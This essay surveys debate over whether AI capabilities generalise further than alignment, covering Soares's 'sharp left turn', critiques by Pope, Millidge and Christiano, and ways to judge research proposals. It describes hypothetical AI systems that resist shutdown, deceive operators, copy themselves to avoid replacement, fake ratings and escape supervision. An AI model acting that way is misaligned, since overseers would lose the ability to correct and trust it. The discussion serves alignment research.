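# Choosing alignment research when capabilities are expected to outrun alignment

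## What it means for capabilities to outrun alignment

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Alignment is also the property the field tries to produce, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Capabilities are what a system can do, and how well, regardless of the purpose. A system can be capable without being aligned. For example, a program that is good at finding security holes in software can use the same skill to report them to the owner or to break in.

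Some researchers expect AI systems to remain capable but stop behaving well in situations unlike anything in their training. Anyone who believes this has reason to doubt the most common methods of making AI systems safe, and has to decide what to work on or fund instead.

### Training and what carries over

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They start with a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and gradually adjust the weights to improve the network's scores on a set of examples and practice tasks. The range of situations in that set is the training distribution, and anything unlike it is "out of distribution". Generalisation means applying what the system learned in training to new situations. Developers cannot directly control it, because every score they use comes from a situation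 the system encountered in training.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a network that learns to detect cows from photographs of cows in grassy fields. The network can do well by relying on the grass. It will do equally well on test photographs of the same kind, because the two different rules "cow" and "cow on a green background" give the same answer for every picture the developers have. But it fails on a photograph of a cow on sand.

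A system's goals can fail in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system learns a goal that fits its training data but goes wrong on new data. Unlike the cow detector, which is merely incompetent on the beach, such a system may be as competent as ever while pursuing the wrong goal.

### Soares's claim

The best-known statement of the worry comes from Nate Soares, who wrote in the 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem* that "capabilities generalize better than alignment", and that every viable plan for alignment would probably have to deal with this. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, and his post expands on a point from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism.

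Soares guesses that at some point one team's system will start to generalise so well, and so far outside its training distribution, that it masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology and can threaten the whole world more or less on its own. It would not need to have been trained for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. As the system's abilities leap, its good behaviour turns out to have been shallow. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". He means that the system becomes general enough to be dangerous, in the way that humans are and chimpanzees are not. He thinks the system could also rewrite itself to become cleverer, but the term does not refer to that.

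The sharp left turn is a stronger claim than the expectation that capabilities will generalise further than alignment. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) says the scenario requires that capabilities generalise across many domains, that previously effective alignment techniques fail during the transition, and that people cannot intervene, either because the transition is too fast or because they make too little progress in time. In the paper's account, the capabilities need not all arrive together or in a sudden jump. A researcher can therefore accept the generalisation claim and doubt the sudden turn. The difference matters a lot in practice because developers have a chance to notice and correct a gradual decline in good behaviour.

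### The mechanism

Capabilities are expected to generalize better than alignment because many different kinds of training push a system towards the same general habits of thought. Winning games, repairing software and planning deliveries have little in common on the surface, but a system does better at each by forming accurate beliefs and working out what follows from them. Once it has these habits, they also work in fields it never trained on. Soares compares the structure underneath the habits to the laws of arithmetic, which account for any number of separate facts about people pooling and sharing apples. He describes the pull towards these habits as an "attractor well", a hollow into which a ball rolls from wherever it starts.

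Goals are under no comparable pressure. Accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, so the goal is what Soares calls a free parameter, a quantity that the rest of the structure does not determine. Training does influence the goal, but only through the situations in the training distribution, where many different goals would lead to the same approved behaviour, just as the two rules about cows agree on every photograph.

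Then the improved reasoning starts to work against the training. Developers have taught the system restraints, such as letting an operator switch it off or keeping its side effects small. But for nearly any goal, a system achieves more if it keeps running, and one that reasons well enough will find that the restraints get in its way. Soares expects the system to drop them, much as a person stops making habitual mistakes in sums after learning arithmetic properly. In a follow-up post, he summarised the argument by saying that the system slides into the capabilities well, its alignment does not generalise similarly well, and the slide probably breaks many of the alignment properties it already had. The prediction of breakage matters because, without it, a more capable system might keep its existing restraints.

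Soares's central analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of their genes that they passed on, through their own children and through relatives. It gave them hunger and sexual pleasure, which led to behaviour that spread genes in their surroundings, but it did not give them fitness as a conscious aim. An observer at the time could have called the apes well aligned with fitness. When humans later became able to reason abstractly, they could have worked out what would maximise their fitness and done that, but they invented condoms instead. Soares adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace the enjoyment of a good meal with a calculation about descendants.

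Other researchers dispute the claim, and some believe the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked why a system wouldn't learn to think accurately about science well before it learns to pursue goals coherently.

### A developer whose tests all pass

Soares invented a developer called OpenMind to show how the failure would look from inside a company. Its staff place AI systems in video games and simulated worlds, and find that simple training is enough to make them pursue an objective described in English. They train them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. They stop the systems from strip-mining in Minecraft, as practice for keeping their impact low. The systems also learn to answer moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent,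 as readily as any other question, and the staff conclude from these results that alignment was easy.

Then the system takes the turn. OpenMind had also trained it out of the reasoning error of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training carries over to new situations, but the training to accept shutdown stops working. The system now tries to avoid being switched off, and deceives the staff when that is useful.

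OpenMind is fiction, and it supports the claim only as far as the mechanism behind it is sound. But it does explain why good test results do little to reassure people who accept the claim. All of OpenMind's tests took place before the turn, and Soares's theory predicts that a system that will later fail can pass them. He expects AI systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, and this improvement to "build a false sense of security".

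This makes the claim hard to test. Soares acknowledges the problem, and thinks people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says two things could change his mind: a technical understanding of intelligence that undermines his model, or AI systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn. He does not specify the thresholds but hopes to recognise them when he sees them, so other people have little to check.

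### Three kinds of research

A behavioural technique trains or tests a system through its outputs. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a chatbot's answers, for instance by choosing the better of two, and training then adjusts the weights to make the kind of answer people prefer more likely. The procedure uses no information about what happens inside the network. Safety evaluations that put a system in a risky situation and record what it does are also behavioural.

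Interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal computations. One simple tool is a probe, a small program that estimates what a network is representing from the numbers passing through it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, lists detecting hidden goals among the problems researchers use such tools to study. Researchers get feedback from proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's systems and stand in for a goal that nobody can test yet. For example, a team might deliberately plant a hidden goal in a model and check whether a probe finds it.

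Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and concepts are, independent of any one kind of AI system. The essay *Why Agent Foundations?* lists some of its questions, including how an agent can model a world bigger than itself. A chess program can hold the whole board in memory, but a robot is part of the world it reasons about. A complete model of that world would have to include the robot and the model inside it, and the robot has no room for one. Researchers in agent foundations want to know what good reasoning is for such an agent. Agent foundations and interpretability both count as understanding-based research, since both aim to explain how a system represents the world and pursues goals.

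### Mechanism is one question, feedback another

People who argue over these kinds of research often confuse two distinctions. One is whether researchers study a system's behaviour or the mechanism that produces it. The other is how much empirical feedback they get, meaning results that show they are wrong soon enough to change course. Agent foundations researchers study mechanisms and run few experiments, so it is easy to assume that studying mechanisms always means getting little feedback.

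Alex Altair (2025) says in *Agent foundations* that he spends his time reading mathematics books and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and that he finds it hard even to think how an experiment would be relevant. He argues that the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist, that building one to find out would be too dangerous, and that present AI models do not display the phenomenon he studies. But he thinks other branches of AI safety, such as research on how to interpret existing models, can usefully experiment on those models.

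Joe Carlsmith draws a similar line in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separating work that people can evaluate through empirical feedback or formal methods from what he calls conceptual alignment research, which is harder to judge. Interpretability experiments and reinforcement learning from human feedback fall on the same side of that line, although the first concerns mechanism and the second behaviour.

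There is also theory about behaviour, which discussions tend to overlook. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose breaking an intention such as "drive safely and comfortably" into many separate requirements, each with a measure of how badly the system does, a range of situations and a limit on acceptable failure. Developers train the system on some of the requirements, and the theory concerns how well it meets the rest. One theorem gives a sufficient number of tests for checking a finished system. Evaluators can estimate how far the system's record on the training requirements overstates its record on the whole collection by drawing 8 log(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements and testing 1/ε examples of each, with a matching check on the training requirements. The estimate is then accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, that comes to about 3,500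 fresh requirements with ten examples each.

All of this concerns outputs. Proving the theorem doesn't show that the requirements capture what people want, a problem Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open. The guarantee also covers only the collection of situations from which the evaluators draw, while Soares worries about situations that developers would not have thought to include in any collection.

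| | Much empirical feedback | Little empirical feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour** | Reinforcement learning from human feedback: raters can see whether the answers improved | Learning theory for alignment: Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorems on requirements outside training |
| **Mechanism** | Interpretability: a probe finds the planted goal or misses it | Agent foundations: definitions and proofs about agents that do not exist yet |

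Anyone persuaded by Soares has a reason to move down the table, from behaviour to mechanism. Moving right as well, away from experiments, requires a separate argument, such as Altair's. Critics also need different arguments for the two moves. Distrust of research that is seldom tested by experiment is a reason to object to agent foundations, but interpretability researchers regularly run experiments. The doubt about their work is whether results on today's systems will still hold for much more capable ones.

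A researcher or funder who finds the generalisation claim plausible has to decide what a proposal must show to count as an answer to the problem, and how much weight to still give results from behavioural training. Within understanding-based work, they have to decide which kind of interpretability to back, whether to back agent foundations at all, and how to recognise progress there when experiments are scarce. Since the claim may be false, they also have to decide how much effort to put into work that depends on it.

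## Turning the belief into a test for research proposals

Expecting capabilities to outrun alignment does not, on its own, tell anyone what to work on. Someone could hold that view and conclude that developers should test their systems more often, or that governments should stop them from building the most capable ones. Concluding that effort should move towards research on how minds work takes some further premises:

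1. AI systems' abilities will carry over far beyond the situations they trained on.
2. Good behaviour that developers instil by rewarding and correcting outputs will not carry over with them.
3. The failure will come with little warning, and people will not be able to undo it.
4. An understanding of how minds represent the world and pursue goals would still apply to the system afterwards.
5. So research effort should move from shaping behaviour to understanding minds.

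Soares defends the first three in his post on the sharp left turn, though not as a numbered argument. In the follow-up, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022), he reviews about a dozen research plans and concludes that most of the field is working on other problems.

He says less about why an understanding of minds would still apply after the turn. He regards alignment as a normal scientific problem, about as hard as others people have solved, and guesses that solving it takes "something more like understanding and mastery" than a few clever ideas. A solution has to keep a system aligned through the turn or align it afterwards. Either way, developers would need to know how to aim a system whose way of thinking has changed.

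### Having only one attempt

If failure will be sudden and permanent, alignment researchers can't rely on ordinary trial and error. When a bridge falls, engineers find out why and build the next one differently, so bridges improve even if the early theories were poor. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 list *AGI Ruin* that people have to succeed on their first attempt at running a system intelligent enough to be dangerous, because failure would leave nobody alive to try again. He accepts that researchers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but those lessons then have to hold for a more powerful one. He and Soares made their case to general readers in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

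Soares thinks that once generally intelligent systems exist, humanity will probably kill itself by accident within a few years unless somebody does something drastic. People would therefore have to master alignment before they had much practice with it. He doesn't expect much more warning than people already have. Some researchers told him they would change their minds if teaching language models ethics turned out to be mysteriously hard, and he replied that his theory doesn't predict such difficulty.

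A common objection is that nobody will get so far ahead. Before a small team has an AI that can master biotechnology, a larger organisation such as a government will have one that is slightly worse, and can use it to stop any single system from taking over. Soares answers with the one real example of intelligence developing. Natural selection worked continuously, yet progress sped up sharply when humans arrived, and their machines now fly faster and higher than any animal and carry far more. His opponents tend to reply that natural selection wasn't very intelligent, or that humans pulled ahead by inventing culture and nothing that develops within human culture could pull ahead of it in the same way. Soares doesn't pursue the argument further in that post.

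Sceptics can also point to how AI has developed since. Training a leading model takes a lot of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and overall progress has been smooth, so they don't expect any single model to give its owner a decisive advantage. When the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, everyone could see the failure and its developer could learn from it. This evidence counts against a sudden leap but doesn't rule one out, because Soares expects the leap at a level of generality that AI systems may not have reached yet.

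### Strong and gradual versions

The strong version of the claim is Soares's sharp left turn. In the gradual version, capabilities still outpace alignment, but the failures first appear in systems too weak to do lasting harm.

Vika and colleagues suggest that a leap could happen when a system gains a skill whose absence had been holding back its other, steadily improving skills. For instance, a system might know a lot about computers and companies without understanding that it is itself a program that a company is training. Once it understands this, it can use everything else it knows to make plans about its own situation, and abilities it had built up slowly would take effect all at once.

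Trial and error regains most of its value if failures arrive gradually and visibly. Suppose a system tries to copy itself to avoid being replaced, but is not yet capable enough to hide the copies. Its developers can change the training and check whether the change still works in the next, more capable system. They can repeat this several times before the stakes are highest. Behavioural tests then provide evidence about whether alignment carries over as capabilities grow, which is what Soares worries about. Understanding minds may still be useful, for example to explain why a system failed a test, but the argument that nothing else will work no longer holds.

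Behavioural work is as valuable as the gradual version implies only if someone can slow down or change course when the results are bad. A company with a rival's release a few months away may just patch the failures its tests found and carry on.

The argument also changes if good behaviour can carry over. Vika and colleagues have a plan that depends on this. Developers would look for a system with good goals before the turn, and only then let it learn about its own situation. Such a system would have a reason to protect its goals, since a future version with different goals would work against its current ones. It could therefore help manage the transition, even if the developers' tools for inspecting it stopped working. One reader pointed out that people would then have done most of the alignment work well before the turn, so the idea of a turn wouldn't affect many decisions.

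Another reader thought this plan missed the main danger, which is that the system will probably keep pursuing its old goals, and people will discover that those goals led to the behaviour they wanted only while the system's options were limited. A system whose real goal is high customer ratings, for example, will be polite and helpful until it can fake the ratings, so protecting that goal through the turn would preserve the problem.

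Finally, an understanding of minds might not still apply after the turn, or might not arrive before it. There would then be no reason to shift effort, even if Soares is right about everything else. Soares himself has doubts about the timing. At the previous decade's rate of progress, he would expect the theoretical research he favours to take a century to produce enough understanding to align a mind. He hopes that early breakthroughs would speed up later ones, or that fifty people would succeed where a handful had not.

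### What Soares asks of a plan

Soares doesn't publish a checklist, but he keeps returning to three questions:

- Would the plan address the problem if it succeeded by its own standards?
- Does it depend on the system gaining all its abilities through training?
- Does it try to go around the problem?

Soares uses "addressing the problem" to mean finding out how to point a highly capable system at something its developers chose and keep it pointed there. He illustrates this with a task from Yudkowsky, in which an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great ability. If the system copies a strawberry instead of doing something else, its developers have shown that they can direct it, and if it then stops, it is probably willing to accept limits. An easier version removes the requirement to stop, and the AI only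 has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Soares thinks people have basically no idea how to build a system that would keep doing even this once its abilities took off. He would consider building one an enormous advance, although it would kill everyone unless it also accepted correction.

Soares raises the question about training in his reply to Vivek Hebbar, another researcher. Hebbar, as the post presents him, suggests that if developers had a perfect measure of what they want, every step of training would make the system a little more capable and a little better behaved, so they could keep training until it was enough of both. Soares objects that many of the system's gains will come from elsewhere, in the same way that much of human ability comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. A system could gain abilities from such sources without becoming any more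 aligned.

Vika and colleagues list some ways this could happen. A system might write documents for itself or build up a memory until it knows enough to behave quite differently. This is easier to imagine now that language models can save notes, strategies and code for later use. How much it matters depends on how closely people supervise the learning. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement over whether capabilities or alignment will generalise further to different assumptions about how autonomous the AI will be. People have many more chances to correct a system that gains most of its abilities through training they oversee than one that learns for a long time on its own.

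Soares's post is better evidence of what he is looking for than of what the other researchers were proposing, so readers should treat his verdicts with some caution. He made up almost all of the conversations, using imaginary versions of real researchers, and he warns that he has probably misunderstood some proposals or made them sound more stupid than they are. He showed a few of the dialogues to the people concerned and skipped the rest to save time. Only the exchange with Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman uses real quotes, because they asked him to quote them. One commenter wrote that he would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases when he could have quoted the researchers' published work.

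### Truthful AI

Owen Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors have proposed making AI systems truthful. In the version of the plan that Soares imagines, developers could ask a truthful system whether it was plotting to deceive them and how to fix that, early enough to act on the answers.

Soares wants to know how the developers would make a system truthful and keep it truthful after the turn. The plan helps only if truthfulness is more likely to survive than other good properties, and he hasn't seen an argument that it is. He thinks truthfulness is a harder target than diamond, which is just carbon atoms bonded in a certain lattice. Whether an AI has been truthful depends on what was in its operators' minds, which ways of translating its alien concepts count as manipulation, and what it can honestly leave out.

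A plan to build a reliably truthful AI system would address the alignment problem if it succeeded, because anyone who could build one would have learned how to direct a system toward a chosen goal. But they would have to learn that first, and the plan doesn't include a way to do it. Soares concludes that the plan amounts to wishing the difficult part were already solved.

Cotton-Barratt replied under the post that he and his co-authors had never tried to solve the difficult part. He thought norms of truthfulness could leave society better prepared for hard challenges, and that the work could attract talented people who wouldn't otherwise think about alignment. Some of what they learned might also be useful for alignment. He would accept Soares criticising him for choosing an easier problem, but not for missing the point. He also said he didn't yet see the central problem clearly, and feared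 that tackling it directly too early would lead him to do work he'd later consider irrelevant.

Another commenter questioned whether anyone who can make an AI truthful or good would, as seems obvious, find it easy to make one that maximises diamond. The way to keep a goal stable might depend on how developers teach it. A method that works by having a system learn about human values might be a real advance and still be useless for specifying something simple like diamond.

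### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, works on getting AI systems to report what they know, including things their ordinary outputs wouldn't reveal. Soares imagines a version in which developers train a second program alongside the main system to report on its knowledge. This reporter alerts them as soon as the system starts to contemplate deception, and another program uses the report to provoke the bad behaviour so that training can remove it.

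Soares first applies the question about training. If the system gains its new abilities from something other than training, the developers may not be able to train the behaviour away, or at least not quickly. He also expects the reporter to stop understanding the system. To illustrate this, he imagines scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout evolution. They decode the visual cortex well enough to tell roughly what an animal is picturing, and their methods still work on primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the scans reveal little about its thoughts on topology.

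The reporter might continue to understand the system by becoming more capable along with it, but the developers would then need to make sure that a second very capable program is reporting honestly. This is the same difficulty as with truthful AI. Soares concludes that the plan avoids the problem by assuming that capabilities grow slowly through training.

Someone from the team replied that Soares had misdescribed the plan. They don't think developers can rely on asking a system whether it is being deceptive, because it may not know. They want answers only to the narrow set of questions needed to judge how good an action's consequences would be. They also see the method as helping to choose the right training target, and Soares's worry as a separate problem about whether the system adopts that target.

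Christiano's more basic complaint was that Soares hadn't stated his problem concretely. He wanted examples of the difficulty and of how it causes particular approaches to fail. He would have found the sharp left turn convincing if researchers had looked at many plausible approaches, found that each failed, and then introduced the idea to describe what the failures had in common, but he didn't think they had done this. He thought Soares had described new ways for a system to gain abilities without saying much about why existing alignment methods couldn't deal with them, and that talk of a "capabilities well" didn't help.

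John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, suspected that Christiano's approach would fail if the hard part was stating the problem both concretely and faithfully. Researchers would then spend their time on whichever parts were easy to state. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant being able to discuss examples and say what would change his mind, rather than being formal.

Another reader noticed that each side was accusing the other of vagueness. Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about the problem, and they thought he and others were vague about solutions. Christiano rejected this because his team was writing down specific algorithms and then looking for cases where the algorithms would do the wrong thing.

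Christiano's complaint makes Soares's first question hard to answer, because people who disagree about what the problem is will also disagree about whether solving something else would address it. Christiano has also said how he would handle some of the mechanisms. If a trained system that has been aligned so far starts searching for better ways to think, he hopes it will also try to think in an aligned way and will treat any new danger as a problem to solve. He compares this to preparing future generations for difficulties that people today can't solve for them. Soares would ask why the system's good intentions would last that long, so the two would still disagree about whether alignment carries over.

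The brain-scanning analogy is also a problem for Soares's own side. If a scanner that works on chimpanzees is no use on humans, the same could be true of any understanding researchers gain from today's AI systems. Ben West, another commenter, pointed out that neuroscientists who want to understand human brains spend a lot of time studying other animals. Rob Bensinger, who helped write the post, replied that they probably do this for ethical reasons, not because it's the fastest way to learn. But he didn't think Soares would call a perfect understanding of current systems useless. He said the main worry is that researchers will face a new problem after the turn and have much less time to solve it. This weaker objection leaves some value in both studying present systems and the Alignment Research Center's approach.

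### AI services

Eric Drexler, another AI researcher, has suggested building many separate AI services, each helping with part of a large task, rather than one system that does everything. In Soares's version, none would be dangerous, because none would pursue its own long-term goals for the world.

Drexler's proposal for AI services is the clearest case of going around the problem. Soares thinks that either the services will lack the most important part of intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem. He objects similarly to Drexler's idea of a restricted language for AI components, which would let them help people without becoming dangerous. He thinks that even if it worked, somebody else would build an unrestricted system that would end the world before the restricted ones could save it.

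One commenter said Soares had misrepresented Drexler, and thought people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been doing so for some time. Another argued that AI could become very useful without getting anywhere near a sharp left turn. If limited systems can do enough to make the world safer, then avoiding the turn is a perfectly good plan, and it doesn't matter how well the plan addresses the turn. Soares partly agrees. He says it's good that some people are looking for a way around the turn, but objects that nearly everyone is doing it. He compares the field to pandemic planners who ignore the worst pandemics and mostly encourage people to eat well to strengthen their immune systems.

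Soares also classes political plans as ways around the problem. He would be glad if AI companies agreed not to race each other, but thinks the opportunity passed in about 2015. Even companies that cooperated would need leaders who could tell a good alignment plan from a bad one. A later commenter thought events since Soares's post had made the political route look better than he allowed, but still gave it no better than even odds of success.

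### Concept extrapolation and natural abstractions

Armstrong and Gorman study what happens to a system's goals when its model of the world becomes more detailed. Their experiments use photographs of faces with words written on them. In the labelled examples, the word always matches the expression, so a program could do well by using either one. The program then receives unlabelled pictures where they differ, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD" on it. As in the cow and grass example, two features could explain the labels, but here the program has to detect the ambiguity and produce both features as candidates for what its trainers wanted.

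Soares understood from their emails that they hoped to get modern image classifiers to ask people about ambiguous pictures. He thinks this is worth doing and would be embarrassing not to try, but that it only helps developers who already know how to aim a powerful system. Bensinger doubted that making an image classifier cautious had much in common with making a very general AI safe, comparing the two to building a safe elevator and building a safe bridge. He also worried that success with classifiers would make people think they were solving alignment.

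Gorman agreed that alignment isn't just a larger version of making narrow systems reliable, and that capabilities form an attractor. But nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive, so she wanted to scale the problem down to something researchers could start on immediately. She admitted that she could only hope some of the methods would generalise. Armstrong said that a system's goals should update at the same time as its model of the world improves, so that becoming more capable immediately makes it more aligned. After many years of work on the subject, he had concluded that the next insights would come from practical experiments instead of philosophy or mathematics. He later complained in the comments that asking people for labels was a minor part of the method, which he had repeatedly tried to play down.

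Armstrong's stated aim does well on Soares's first question, because a system whose goals improved along with its abilities would not have the problem. Soares accepts that some form of the work could help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations, but he doubts that experiments on image classifiers lead towards the aim, and he remarks that it's "cheap to say" that a solution should generalise. Because a team's goal and its current work can easily get different answers to his questions, anyone using them has to apply them to both.

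Soares likes Wentworth's research on natural abstractions best of these proposals. Its main hypothesis is that the world itself largely determines which concepts are useful, so people could recognise an alien mind's concepts. If that's right, researchers could identify what a system is thinking about even after its way of thinking had changed, which would be a first step towards aiming the system at something. The plan doesn't depend on where the system's gains come from, and it doesn't try to avoid very capable systems. Soares was delighted to find a plan that would address the problem if it worked, but he doubts the hypothesis and expects the plan to fail.

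Soares then has his imaginary Wentworth admit that he is mostly working on a description of human values instead. The real Wentworth said this was wrong, and that he spent most of his time on how minds represent abstractions. He wanted claims that researchers could test on many existing systems, backed by theorems showing that the claims extend to new kinds of system. Such theorems would be a direct argument that understanding can still hold after the turn, the premise Soares defends least.

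### Soares's overall count

Soares counts about three approaches supported by his own institute that attack part of the problem. Natural abstractions could help if it went far better than he expects. Very ambitious interpretability perhaps could too, but he thinks it would have to meet three demanding conditions. He puts concept extrapolation and current interpretability research among approaches that might make things slightly safer if someone else solved the main problem. He thinks at least nine others, including truthful AI, eliciting latent knowledge and AI services, either assume the problem away or try to avoid it.

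An outsider might be suspicious that the institute's own projects did so well. Soares says it is no coincidence, because the institute funds, or offers to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thinks would help. That is a reasonable explanation, but it also means the funding isn't independent evidence that his judgement is right.

A plan can do well on these questions even if Soares expects it to fail. He doubts every plan on the list, and mainly wants more people to try. He would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated plans that he expected to fail, as long as each would solve the problem if it succeeded. He is asking for many attempts at the same problem, not for funders to back whichever plan looks most likely to produce results.

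Researchers who don't expect a sharp left turn have less reason to use Soares's questions. Rohin Shah, whose approach Soares also criticised, agreed that his plans don't deal with the scenario and said this was because he thinks it's unlikely. Shah plans to make the people and tools overseeing an AI system as good as possible at finding problems in what it does and how it reasons. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of about 20 per cent and took several other possibilities seriously. Someone in Ngo's position would benefit from knowing how a proposal does under the gradual version as well as the strong one.

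### Trying the questions on a 2026 proposal

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) is a good proposal to try this test on, because it is about whether good behaviour generalises. They would train a system on some requirements and test it on new ones.

Under the strong version, the proposal does badly on Soares's first question, because even complete success would cover only the situations that the evaluators sample from. After a sudden leap in ability, the system might face a situation that nobody had thought to include, in which it has a real opportunity to escape supervision and a workable plan for doing so.

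The proposal also has trouble with the question about training. Evaluators test a finished system, but if it then spends months building up its own notes and skills, the company is no longer running the system they tested, even if nobody has changed its weights. The proposal doesn't avoid the problem, though, since Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are trying to make good behaviour generalise. Soares would probably place it near concept extrapolation, as something useful to people who already know how to aim a powerful system.

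Under the gradual version, the same proposal looks much better. When a system fails unexpectedly, its developers can write new requirements to cover the failure, and they can repeat the whole check each time the system gains memory, a new tool or a round of training. A falling score would give them the early warning that the gradual version makes possible.

How early the warning comes depends on how many tests evaluators can run. To get an estimate accurate to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, they need about 3,500 fresh requirements with ten examples each, or roughly 35,000 tests. An estimate this rough could easily miss a decline of a few percentage points between one system and the next. Narrowing the margin to 0.02 takes about 88,000 requirements with 50 examples each, or around 4.4 million tests, about 125 times as many. A company might manage this if a program can grade the answers,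 but it would struggle if people had to grade them or write the requirements by hand.

A funder who believes the gradual version could therefore ask who will write and grade the tests, how often the developers will repeat them, and what they will do if the score falls. More tests of the same kind wouldn't satisfy someone who believes the strong version. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would have to explain what inside the system makes it meet the requirements, and why that would survive a change in how the system thinks. Their theorems cover only outputs, so this would take a different kind of research.

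## Deciding how far to discount behavioural training

When a system behaves well in training and passes its tests, most people take that as some evidence that it will behave well later. Anyone who accepts the generalisation claim has to give this evidence less weight, and someone who accepts the strong version may give it almost none. Some researchers think the claim is wrong, so a funder should know how good the case against it is before dismissing the evidence almost entirely.

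### Pope on evolution

Soares's central analogy is with human evolution. Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap in capabilities had a cause that is absent from AI training.

Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes reach the next generation, and natural selection changes the mix of genes slightly each time. Pope estimates that a human brain, updating itself twice a second for twenty years, makes about 1.2 billion changes while natural selection makes one. Once people could teach their children, some of that learning was preserved. Even if only one part in 10,000 was, he calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, passing on what they learned explains humans' rapid progress without any sudden improvement in their brains.

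AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove. They use their computing power to train one large model, not millions of small ones that they then delete, so Pope doesn't see where they could find an untapped reserve a billion times larger than their current effort. To repeat what evolution did, they would have to build a learner whose objective had nothing to do with human values, give it about a billion times more computation than the process overseeing it, and leave it unsupervised.

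He also rejects the lesson about goals. Soares treats humans as a system that trained in the ancestral environment and went wrong in the modern one, but each person alive today learned from scratch in modern surroundings. Modern people and their ancestors are therefore separately trained systems, whereas a failure to generalise would require a single system that learned in the first environment and misbehaved in the second.

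Pope expects alignment techniques to survive most advances in capability. He lists eight techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances, such as a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. He expects none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. If developers switched to a model that looks things up in a store of documents, they might have to adjust the settings of their feedback training, but he thinks ordinary engineering could fix that. He urges people to test these predictions by picking a technique and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective. All eleven advances are fairly small changes to familiar kinds of model, so even if every technique survived all of them, that would be weak evidence about a much larger change.

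He makes one exception, which complicates the case for moving from behavioural training to interpretability. Many interpretability methods depend on the details of a network's internal structure, so he thinks a new architecture is more likely to break them than to break feedback training. A funder who discounts behavioural work because it may not survive the next advance should also ask whether interpretability work would survive it.

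Pope's argument removes the analogy but not the mechanism behind it. Accurate beliefs still help with almost any goal, and training may still fix them more firmly than it fixes the goal. He also does not rule out rapid progress, which could happen if AI systems speed up AI research or if they seek out and refine their own training data. He considers the second riskier, because models get their values mostly from data, and a model that keeps reworking its own data could drift from what people want. One reader added that humans seem to have made a second leap once enough of them came together, and suspected that it was caused by general features of intelligence, which an AI might share.

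### Millidge on judging outcomes

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He thinks it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, so a system's grasp of what people want should reach further than its abilities. Part of his evidence is that reward models, which learn to score another model's answers as people would, are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they help to train.

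In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes illustrates this side of the dispute with the example of an artificial plague. He has no idea how to make one, but he knows he doesn't want anyone to do it. An AI that had learned people's preferences could likewise have the right attitude to things nobody can do yet, and ask when it was unsure.

This is a good reason to expect a capable system to know what people want, but a weaker reason to expect it to act on that knowledge. In Soares's story about OpenMind, the system understands that its operators want to be able to switch it off, and uses this understanding to deceive them.

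Outcomes can also be harder to judge than in the plague example, where the harm is obvious. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a model asked to make a program run faster. It may produce sophisticated code that passes every supplied test but has a subtle bug on an untested input. Such bugs may become harder to find as the model gets better at programming, so the people or programs judging its work have to improve too.

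### How much a system learns between checks

Byrnes also explains why an AI system's autonomy matters so much. He starts with the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new information, because they thought of ideas, threw out the bad ones and built on the rest. AI systems can do something similar in formal mathematics, where a program can confirm that a proof is correct. Law, business and moral philosophy have no such program, so people have to rely on their sense of whether an idea is coherent.

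A system that could keep up this cycle in any field would keep discovering new things to do, so it would repeatedly put itself in situations unlike its training. Its ways of finding the truth would still work there, since a false belief leads to failed predictions in any field, but nothing in the world corrects a bad goal in the same way.

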